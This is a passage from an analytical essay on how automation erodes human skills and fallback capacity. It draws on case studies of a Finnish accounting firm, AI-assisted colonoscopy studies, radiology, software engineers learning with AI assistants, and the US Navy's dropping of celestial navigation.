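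An organisation may also lose skills without being complacent. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose managers foresee the loss of skill and still let much of it happen, because practice costs money and adds less when the software is good. Warning such managers would change nothing, because they already know. They would need a reason to pay for practice, such as a rule or greater liability for errors. At AccComp, complacency is the better explanation, since the team leader said nobody had recognised the risk while the software was running. But cost mattered there too. In the 2018 study, the accounting manager said profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that automation was "the way to go".

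### Why nobody noticed

In laboratory experiments, people check automation less when it has usually been right, and AccComp's software was nearly always right. Penttinen told Athow that it was in a way "too perfect". The tax office stopped finding errors and the auditors had no complaints, which suggested the reports were good but didn't show whether an accountant could have produced one alone. In the hospital that Ehsan and colleagues studied, faster planning and slightly better plans also hid the clinicians' loss of skill from the organisation.

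AccComp could easily have run an AI-off drill, which would have revealed the problem. The software's past reports were an almost perfect answer key. A manager could have picked ten old client files, hidden the results and asked each accountant to produce the tax report in Excel. The accountants would have had to start from a blank sheet, because a template with a line for the depreciation difference would have reminded them of the step they had forgotten.

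Checking other people's work needs a different test. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors among correct cases and asking people to find them without the software. The test must also count false alarms, since someone who rejects every report will catch every error. The two rates combine into a single score:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct cases wrongly flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50 percent at zero. Someone who flags good and bad reports equally often scores zero. Someone who catches half the errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the correct reports scores about 1.6. In the paper's numerical example, the same person catches 91 percent with the software's help and scores about 3.0. Repeating the unaided test over the years would show whether skill is fading. But even with 100 faulty and 100 correct cases, the score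 is uncertain by about 0.25 either way, so a small team could detect a collapse more easily than a slow decline.

Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, asked auditors from three international firms to list, without their software, the main business risks in an industry they knew. Those whose usual software gave them little help listed more of the relevant risks. The firms may also have differed in whom they hired and how they trained them, so the study does not prove that the software caused the gap, but it does show that testing auditors without their software is practical.

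Large firms do not seem close to doing this routinely. In 2025, Britain's audit regulator found that the country's six largest audit firms were not measuring how AI and other automated tools affected audit quality, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025). Even if the firms had measured this, good results could have hidden a loss of skill, because the auditors would have been using the tools.

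### Was it only a transition cost?

AccComp recovered, so the episode could be seen as an ordinary disruption from changing systems. The software saved time and prevented errors for seven years. The firm then hired consultants and went through a difficult period of retraining. Keeping every accountant in practice during those years might have cost more. Rinta-Kahila writes that the accounting manager still thought the software highly beneficial and believed that complacency had caught his team off guard. The manager may well be right about the benefit, but neither study gives the costs needed to check.

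Gan and Gan's simulations show how this could be true. They compare organisations with better and worse automated checkers, where each organisation keeps as much human skill as is worth its cost.

| | Weakest checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors missed during outages | 23.0% | 41.3% |
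| Errors missed over the long run, outages included | 15.0% | 8.8% |

These figures come from a model with assumed costs and are not forecasts. In the model, the organisation with the best checker makes fewer errors overall, although its people do far worse when the checker fails. Retraining then closes most of the gap. If an error costs the same whenever it happens and can be corrected later, it is reasonable to let the skill decline.

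The argument fails when errors made during the outage are much worse than other errors or cannot be left to be corrected later. Gan and Gan point out that a promise to retrain cannot replace a reserve of skill, because training does not improve decisions made before it takes effect. Suppose a team loses 10 percent of its skill each month without practice, and new training takes four months to help. To avoid falling below the minimum skill it needs before then, the team must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37, times that minimum. AccComp's team probably started well below the minimum, but the firm had time to correct its clients' records afterwards.

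The firm also had people to learn from. The head of the unit knew fixed-asset accounting well, the team leader understood it well, and Sue had done it by hand. Such people can still be around after seven years, but after twenty-five most would have retired, and if rival firms had automated too, there might be few experienced accountants to hire. The software company's consultants were the last resort. They would have been unavailable if the company had gone bankrupt, and might also be unavailable if the customer had just dropped the supplier itself, as the Pentagon did when it removed Anthropic's AI model Claude in 2026.

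The documents were just as important. AccComp kept an offline copy of its old records, and the software followed fixed rules, so accountants could work out those rules from its results. A subscription service might leave a former customer with neither the records nor the manual, and a machine-learning model may have no short set of rules to recover. In *The AI paradox*, Jędrzejka treats the opacity of such models as linked to the loss of the basic tasks on which accountants learn.

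Modern AI could also make recovery easier. An accountant in Amy's position today could describe the new system to a general-purpose AI model and would probably find the missing allocation within minutes. For bookkeeping, that fallback might be good enough, if the firm could still use that model when it lost the one it normally relied on. It would be less useful to someone who had to act before there was time to ask.

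## Endoscopists working without their AI

Endoscopy clinics can notice a loss of skill more easily than the Finnish accounting firm could, because many record how often each doctor finds the growths that a colonoscopy is meant to detect. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly drawing the tube out. The doctor is looking mainly for adenomas, growths that are usually harmless but can turn into cancer over several years, and generally removes them on the spot. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one.

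Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) note in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* that patients of doctors with higher adenoma detection rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer after a colonoscopy. If a clinic's rate falls by six percentage points, about 60 of every 1,000 patients examined go home with adenomas that its doctors would previously have found. Most of those adenomas would never become cancer, but nobody can tell which ones will, and a patient who believes their bowel is clear may not come back for years.

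Detection software analyses the camera's picture live and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients when using the software and 36.7 percent when working without it. Results in ordinary practice are less consistent. Zhou's hospital tried a system for three months, saw no benefit and did not keep it.

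### Four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The nineteen endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. In the three months after, they found an adenoma in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it, or 22.4 percent. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been.

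The centres were taking part in a randomised trial of AI in cancer screening. The software switched on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients. This arrangement began only when the software was introduced, so it allows a fair comparison only between AI days and AI-free days in the second period, when all the doctors had already used AI. The evidence for deskilling comes from a non-randomised comparison of the second period with the first.

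### Different patients or less careful doctors

The later patients were slightly younger (a median age of 59, compared with 62), which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. But more than a third of the records didn't give the reason for the examination, and the mix of patients had probably changed in other ways. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to work through their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The patients who had been waiting may have had less wrong with them.

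The near doubling may also suggest that the doctors were rushed, but this is unclear because they had stopped doing screening examinations and their total workload may not have risen much. The study has no data on how long each doctor took to withdraw the tube, which would help to settle the question. Zhou considers this omission important.

On AI days, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which is also below the original 28.4 percent. If the software helps, and the doctors had lost only some of their unaided ability, the rate on AI days should have matched or beaten the old one. The fall in both rates suggests that something affected the whole second period, such as patients having fewer adenomas to find. The doctors may also have become less careful on AI days too. Budzyń and colleagues go further and suggest, from the same figures, that AI looks good in randomised trials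 partly because the doctors in the comparison groups have got used to AI and do worse without it. Zhou replies that one would have to check, trial by trial, whether those doctors had used AI at all.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections to the study and gives weight to the fact that detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is fairly weak because the doctors found only about 50 advanced adenomas in the first period and 40 in the second, too few to reveal a moderate decline, and a distracted doctor would probably still notice the larger ones.

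The fall was also uneven. Five of the nineteen endoscopists were women, and their combined rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, which accounts for well over half of the overall fall. The men's rate dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could be chance. Doctors who have had an unusually good three months tend to do worse in the next three even if nothing else changes. This may explain why the best performers' rates fell furthest, but it does not explain why the rate for the whole group fell.

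Even if the doctors' own performance did decline, skill decay is an unlikely cause, because it comes from lack of practice, and these doctors did almost as many unaided diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period as in the first. Three months is also very short compared with their average of nearly 28 years' experience. Reduced attention is a more likely cause. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less over the picture when software was marking growths. Doctors who are used to waiting for the software to mark growths may keep waiting when they work without it.

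Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded in a letter to the journal with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They suggest that doctors with AI may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and judging what they find. They see no harm in this as long as hospitals preserve the ability to work unaided, for instance through regular AI-off practice. But if the doctors in the study had redirected their effort usefully, one would expect better results with AI than before the software arrived, and the Polish figures show no such gain. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

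### Three years in Japan

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline at one Japanese centre between January 2021 and December 2023. The centre had installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They also plotted a running total of successes and failures for each group of doctors, a line that bends up or down when performance changes.

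Doctors who found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients before the software arrived later improved, even in the rooms without it. Those who started below 25 percent showed no significant change in those rooms. So neither group appeared to get worse there, and the better doctors may have learned something from the software. But doctors can also improve over three years by gaining experience, which could hide some harm caused by the AI, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the results, points out that the research team included people who had developed the system.

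In February 2026, the journal published a dispute about these data. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors had found 31 invasive cancers without the software and 16 with it. They suggest that the software's boxes draw doctors' attention to tiny, trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones.

The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and the cancers averaged about two centimetres across. A doctor would hardly overlook something so large because of a box elsewhere on the screen. The team thinks the two groups of patients more likely differed in some way that the matching missed. This is reasonable, but it weakens the original study. If the matching failed to balance the patients for cancer, it may also have failed to do so for adenomas, and the reassuring result about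 unaided detection depends partly on the patients being comparable.

### Taking the software away in Norway

In both Poland and Japan, doctors kept switching between working with the software and without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) instead followed thirteen Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The researchers counted examinations that found a growth of at least five millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the growth is an adenoma.

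The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 percent of patients before using the software, 26.7 percent while using it and 27.2 percent afterwards. Three of them did better afterwards than before, and three did worse. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the software. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 percent, but this was no better than at the start once the researchers allowed for differences between the patients.

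Yuichi Mori, an endoscopist at the University of Oslo, worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies. He and his Norwegian colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary, appearing while doctors alternate between working with and without AI and fading once the AI is gone. Reduced attention would explain this pattern better than lost skill would. But the Norwegian evidence has three gaps. The margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall of about five points. Those doctors also got no benefit from the software, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. Finally, the measure leaves out the smallest growths, which a less attentive doctor would be most likely to miss.

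### A trial that could tell the explanations apart

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to randomise doctors or whole clinics, because the possible harm is to the doctor. Some doctors would get the software and others would work without it during the same months. Every doctor would also take an occasional unaided test on recorded colonoscopies with known adenomas. After a year, the researchers would remove the software and keep measuring. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

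| If the cause is | Doctors who never had AI | Unaided test on recordings | After the AI is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different patients | Rate falls too | No change | Rate follows the mix of patients |
| Heavier workload | Rate falls too, with faster withdrawals | No change | Rate follows the workload |
| Less attention on AI-free days | No fall | Little change, since doctors know it is a test | Quick recovery |
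| Lost skill | No fall | Scores drop | Slow recovery, with practice |

Such a trial would need roughly 3,400 unaided examinations in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 25 percent, and more in practice because one doctor's results tend to resemble each other. The hospitals for US military veterans could run a trial of this size. Dominitz and colleagues installed detection software at 42 randomly selected facilities and compared them with 97 others, over more than 334,000 colonoscopies. According to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the facilities with the software and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the others. If the facilities with the software now switched it off on random days, the others would provide the comparison that the Polish study lacked.

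### Radiologists and silent software

The strongest recent evidence from radiology concerns automation bias (mistakes doctors make while the AI is running) rather than deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 39 percent with AI prompts and 71 percent without them. The experiment shows that a missing prompt can mislead an expert as badly as a wrong one, but the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the effect in a real clinic is unknown.

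In an editorial on the experiment, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues may not notice when an update to the AI or the mammography machine makes the AI less accurate. They would then have no reason to work without it.

Mammography may also be a better place than colonoscopy to look for true skill decay. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. Both results give hospitals strong reasons to adopt it. But the radiologists got less practice because they did far less reading, whereas an endoscopist with AI still does the whole examination. A hospital that used the reduced workload to employ fewer radiologists would also lose spare staff. No comparable study seems to have tested the unaided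 work of pathologists, who search microscope slides for small abnormalities, after they have used AI.

### What clinicians fear

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health workers in which 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses worried about losing skills. Such surveys measure concern, and doctors are not especially good at judging how AI affects their own performance. In the veterans' hospitals, 40 percent of the endoscopists who answered a survey had noticed no effect on their detection rate, although the overall rate had risen by about four points.

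Some of the lost skills may turn out not to matter. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, told a conference that he once worried about younger colleagues who had trained in keyhole surgery and did not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He now says that surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). Lost skills may also matter less in routine colonoscopy if the detection software stops working, because a clinic can usually postpone the examination or use another supplier's system. These options don't help if the software keeps running but starts to miss more adenomas, and a clinic that records only its results with AI may attribute the lower detection rate to its patients.

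## Software engineers and the people who would replace them

Unlike the Polish endoscopists, who had each done thousands of colonoscopies before they worked with AI, a software engineer who starts a first job in 2026 may hardly ever have programmed without it. An essay from Brookings argues that today's experts get so much out of AI because they spent years developing the judgment to direct it, and that too few people are now following them. If a company's coding tools failed tomorrow, its senior engineers could probably take over. Many of them will have retired by 2040, and it is less clear who could take over then. Researchers have studied this problem, called never-skilling, most directly in software.

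### Learning a new library with and without AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised trial at Anthropic that asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had all used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small pieces of code: a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone could read instructions and search the web. Half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write correct code for both tasks on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

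The AI group scored 50 percent on average and the other group 67 percent. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, which may be due to chance. However, all of them completed both tasks, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the AI users had run into fewer of them. The median AI user ran into one error during the task, compared with three for the median programmer without AI. Some of these errors taught people how Trio works. For example, calling certain functions only prepares a job, and the programmer must add "await" to run it. Anyone who forgot got a warning that the job had never run and had to work out why.

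Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
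| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33 percent. The twelve in the last three averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the programmers who had no AI. So people could use the assistant and still learn as much as those without it, in about the same time. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more capable or curious to begin with.

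The trial lasted about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the task. Participants received a flat fee of $150 and didn't need Trio for a job. More than nine in ten had at least four years of programming experience, so the trial shows how working programmers pick up one new tool, which differs from how a beginner learns to program. GPT-4o is also far behind today's coding agents, which write, run and correct code with little human help. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because people need to think even less. That seems likely for someone who only wants the task done, but a better AI may also teach better when someone asks it questions.

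Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping participants from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35 percent of those who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings. A firm that runs an AI-off drill should expect to need similar checks.

### When the learning lasts

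*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) tested students immediately after they finished their work and again two days later, to see whether the AI users would catch up. Fifty-five computer science undergraduates did three exercises in the programming language C, using either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT users earned 89 percent of the marks for their code, against 69 percent for the others. But they correctly answered only 41 percent of the questions about the work in the first quiz, against 53 percent for the others, and 39 percent against 52 percent in the second. Both groups forgot little over the two days, so the ChatGPT users had evidently learned less. Some of the questions were about details of the students' own solutions, though, and people tend to remember code they wrote better than code they pasted.

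Other beginners have shown no such loss. *It's Complicated* (2026) reports an experiment in which 69 learners aged 10 to 17 practised with or without an AI code generator. Those who had the generator did better during practice. When both groups later worked without it, their results did not differ significantly, either immediately after practice or a week later.

The largest of these experiments concerned school mathematics. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues divided nearly 1,000 high-school students between ordinary practice, practice with an unrestricted chatbot and practice with a guided AI tutor. Tsipursky (2026) reports in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that the chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent, but its users then scored 17 percent lower than the students without AI on an exam where AI was not allowed. The tutor ran on the same model but withheld solutions and prompted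 students to work through the problems. It raised practice scores by 127 percent, but its users' exam results were not measurably different from those of students who had practiced without AI. A school that looked only at the practice scores would have overestimated how much both tools helped students learn.

There is also evidence that people can learn more with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. People who had asked the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had asked it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

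The best evidence from a workplace comes from a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI that suggested replies during live conversations. According to Tsipursky, the agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents improved most. When the system went down, agents who had worked with it kept part of their improvement. The study covered one kind of work at one firm, and the outages were not a randomised test, but it shows that beginners can learn from an AI that does part of their job.

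Tsipursky hypothesizes that support agents may have learned because they saw good replies and then saw how customers reacted, while a student who copies a finished solution sees neither the reasoning nor what would have happened with a worse one. None of the studies tested this directly, but it fits Shen and Tamkin's recordings and Contractor and Reyes's results, where people who sought explanations did well. A firm that wants its juniors to learn therefore has some control over whether they do, because it decides how they use the tool and whether they get time to understand the result.

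### Giving up and guessing

Programmers spend much of their time stuck, and a learner who gives up quickly will not learn much. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI help makes people give up sooner. They gave some participants an assistant that already had the answers, then removed it without warning.

In their best-controlled experiment, 585 adults worked on fractions. On the last three problems, which everyone did alone, those who had used AI solved 71 percent and the others 77 percent. The AI users also skipped more problems, 10 percent against 7, but that difference may be due to chance. The gaps were larger in a smaller experiment on reading comprehension, where AI users answered 76 percent of questions correctly and skipped 8 percent, while the others answered 89 percent correctly and skipped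 1 percent. In the fractions experiment, people who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had worked alone.

A quarter of an hour was too short for these adults to forget fractions. They had missed some practice and perhaps got used to instant answers, and their pay didn't depend on trying. An engineer whose company is losing money by the minute has a much better reason to persist. The experiments are more worrying for learners, who can skip a hard exercise without immediate consequences.

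Learners also need to notice what they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about minor details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. When its advice appeared automatically and no money was at stake, people declined 1 percent of the questions, compared with 35 percent without AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people's confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI advice, although their answers were less often right.

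People consulted the AI less and got more answers right when they earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. So they could still use their own judgment when they had a reason to. The experiments used film trivia and did not measure learning, and they do not show how people behave when the advice is usually right.

### How sensible delegation can leave a firm without experts

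AI advice at work is usually right, so it usually makes sense to follow it. Catrinescu (2026) argues in *The Capability Transfer* that a junior employee can be right to follow it every time and still lose the practice that would have made them an expert. Catrinescu makes this argument with a mathematical model that extends the single-worker model in *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026).

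The earlier model has two equations, with the highest possible skill set at 1:

output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

yearly change in skill = κ[(1 − u) − S]

Here S is the worker's skill and u is the share of the work done with AI. The AI contributes α regardless of the user's skill, and β sets how much more it contributes when the user is skilled. γ reduces the benefit of each further increase in delegation, and κ is the speed of learning and forgetting. Skill stops changing when S equals 1 − u, so someone who delegates a quarter of the work eventually keeps three quarters of the skill.

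With Caosun and Aral's illustrative values (α = 0.8, β = 1.3, γ = 1, κ = 0.3), a fully skilled engineer without AI produces 1 unit of work. A manager who looks about three years ahead will settle on delegating 26 percent of that work. If the engineer delegated that much from the first day, output would rise to about 1.22, then fall to about 0.94 as skill declined, which is less than the engineer produced without AI. The manager's choice is still rational over that horizon, because the gains come early and the losses come late. A manager who looked ten years ahead would delegate only 14 percent.

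Catrinescu applies this to a firm with senior and junior staff. AI first takes over work that people have thoroughly written down, which used to be the juniors' work. The seniors handle what is left, such as odd cases and problems that depend on knowing the firm. In the model, juniors become seniors only by practising without AI on work that AI does not yet cover. The supply of new seniors, compared with 2022, is therefore a product of three things: how many juniors the firm employs, how much of their work they do unaided, and how much work the AI leaves uncovered. In the main scenario for 2035, that is

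0.96 × 0.43 × 0.87 ≈ 0.36

The firm trains new seniors at about a third of the old rate, mainly because its juniors do only 43 percent of their work unaided. It saves 21 percent of its wage bill that year. The shortage of seniors begins in 2032 and leaves 1.5 percent of the firm's work undone in 2035, rising to 9 percent by 2050. By 2035, an average junior would need nine years of unaided practice to reach senior level, compared with about five in 2022, so a firm that discovered the shortage during an emergency could do very little about it in time.

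The firm could give juniors a fifth of the hard, uncovered work to do without AI. This would raise the supply of new seniors from 0.36 to 0.59 of the old rate, but mistakes and slower work would reduce each year's output by about 4 percent. A manager judged on this year's results has little reason to accept that loss, especially if rival firms don't.

These dates depend on many values that Catrinescu had to assume, so they are not forecasts. One is the speed at which AI companies' models take over work that now needs experience, which nobody has measured. If that speed is close to zero, firms employ fewer juniors but keep their seniors. In the model, the number of seniors falls 7 to 14 percent by mid-2026, depending on the scenario, but in US payroll data it is flat or rising. Catrinescu also assumes that practice with AI teaches people nothing, which is hard to reconcile with Shen and Tamkin's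 trial, where some people who used AI learned as much as anyone. The model does show that the supply of experts can shrink without anyone in the firm being careless.

### Fewer beginners

Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. They found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses.

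The 19 percent figure compares employment in the more exposed occupations with employment in the less exposed ones. Catrinescu quotes an 11 percent fall in this age group's employment in the more exposed occupations since November 2022, and a 10 percent rise in the others. Since 0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81, roughly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell further, by about 20 percent between its peak in late 2022 and September 2025.

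AI is not the only possible cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Firms under pressure often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts young people first, so the stability of older workers' jobs does not prove that AI is responsible. But the gap has kept widening, from 15 percent to 19 percent in the latest year, which is evidence for an AI effect. So is the fact that the decline is concentrated in occupations where AI replaces tasks, while employment has been flat or rising in those where it mainly assists people.

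The evidence from other countries is mixed. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites research that found similar negative effects on the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in Britain and the United States, beginning in 2022. But the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that the part language models play in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited", as Catrinescu notes. In the euro area, youth employment in information and communication technology fell 18.6 percent in three years, but the European Central Bank attributes the general weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from DG Trésor in the French finance ministry, concludes that researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect, partly because firms still make only modest use of it.

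Evidence on employers' hiring plans is also mixed. In May 2026, US advertisements for entry-level jobs were 7.5 percent below the previous year's level, while advertisements for senior jobs were 14.7 percent above it. Yet a spring survey found that employers planned to hire 5.6 percent more graduates from the class of 2026, and IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, partly to have enough senior staff in the future. AI probably explains part of the fall in junior hiring in the United States, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

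The cause of the decline in hiring matters for fallback capacity mainly because it affects how long the decline will last. If a weak economy is responsible, hiring should recover, although some people who couldn't get a first job in software may have settled into other work by then. If AI is responsible, the gap may keep widening. Headcounts also don't measure how much each beginner learns, and a small group of well-trained juniors could be a better reserve than a large group who have only approved an agent's code.

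### What an engineer would still need to know

Programmers have lost skills before without much harm. Few can read the machine code that computers run. They rarely need to, because compilers almost never make mistakes when they translate more readable languages into machine code, and a small number of specialists maintain the compilers. Perhaps the ability to read Python will become just as rare, and engineers in 2040 will need to be good at describing what they want, dividing work among agents and checking the results.

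Suppose an online shop starts charging some customers twice. Its AI agent has proposed three repairs, all of which passed the tests, and the double charges continue. An engineer who has to find the fault needs several kinds of knowledge:

- how two copies of a program can run at once and each handle the same payment;
- how to read the code and the records of what it did, to see where this could happen;
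- how to design a check that would distinguish this explanation from others;
- how this particular shop works, for instance that its old connection to the bank resends any request that takes longer than thirty seconds.

The engineer does not need to remember the exact commands or type the repair, because an AI or a manual can supply those once the engineer has found the cause. Shen and Tamkin similarly think programmers will have less need to remember syntax but will still need to read code, understand concepts and find errors in order to supervise AI. In their trial, AI users fell furthest behind in finding errors.

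If the shop's AI service had only gone offline, another company's model would be a good substitute. That model would help less with the double charges if nobody had written down how the bank connection behaves. Catrinescu gives similar examples of knowledge that no AI company can learn from its other customers, such as a firm's old systems and the reasons for a decision it made in 2019. The comparison with compilers doesn't hold here, because the few specialists who can maintain a compiler for everyone don't know why one shop's payments fail.

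Catrinescu accepts that juniors will learn new skills, but asks how they will find out when the AI is wrong. A senior can tell them, if there are still seniors around. Otherwise they can wait for something to break, which may take years, or do the task themselves and compare the results. Juniors who use AI and answer for the consequences may also learn where it tends to fail, and that may be what the job requires. Catrinescu leaves this possibility open, and it may be the strongest reply to the worry about never-skilling.

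As a precaution, firms could have juniors write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. This would take some of the juniors' time, but the firm could still use the AI's repair, so quality wouldn't suffer. Bastani's results with a guided tutor suggest that making people attempt a problem can at least prevent harm to their learning, though a school exam is very different from a failing payment system.

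Engineers who have to work without AI may also get less help from other engineers. On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, new questions fell from more than 200,000 a month in 2014 to about 1,400 in July 2026, according to figures Catrinescu collected. The decline began before ChatGPT appeared and accelerated afterward. The old answers are still there, but an engineer with a strange error in a recent library may find no public discussion of it.

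## The US Navy's loss and recovery of seamanship and navigation skills

In 2003 the US Navy closed the classroom course for new ship's officers, mainly to save money. Automation played a smaller and less direct part. Fifteen years later, inspectors still had doubts about how well most of its junior officers could handle a ship. By then the Navy had also stopped teaching officers to find their position from the stars, because satellites had made the skill seem unnecessary, and had later started again. A software firm that stops training juniors takes a similar risk, since it may not run short of experts for many years.

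### Finding a position from the stars

A navigator uses a sextant to measure how high a star stands above the horizon, and notes the exact time. An almanac gives the point on Earth directly beneath the star at that moment. If the star is 50 degrees above the horizon, it is 40 degrees from being overhead. Each degree is 60 nautical miles on the Earth's surface, so the ship is somewhere on a circle around that point with a radius of 2,400 nautical miles. A second star gives a second circle, and the ship is at one of the two places where the circles cross, which are usually too far apart to confuse. A clock that is four seconds wrong can shift the calculated position by a mile. In clear weather, a good navigator gets within a mile or two of the ship's true position, while GPS, the American satellite system, gets within a few metres in any weather.

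The Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation in stages. *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant* (Laursen, 2015) reports that the Naval Academy, which trains many of the Navy's officers, ended its course in 1998. At first, students still learned to use a sextant but typed the readings into a computer instead of doing the calculation themselves, according to TheBlaze's *There was a stir when the Naval Academy stopped teaching this* (2015). *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the Navy's training programme at civilian universities dropped the subject in 2000 and the Academy removed it altogether in 2006. An officer in the Academy's navigation department told a newspaper, "We went away from celestial navigation because computers are great," but added that the problem was the lack of a backup (quoted in Laursen, 2015).

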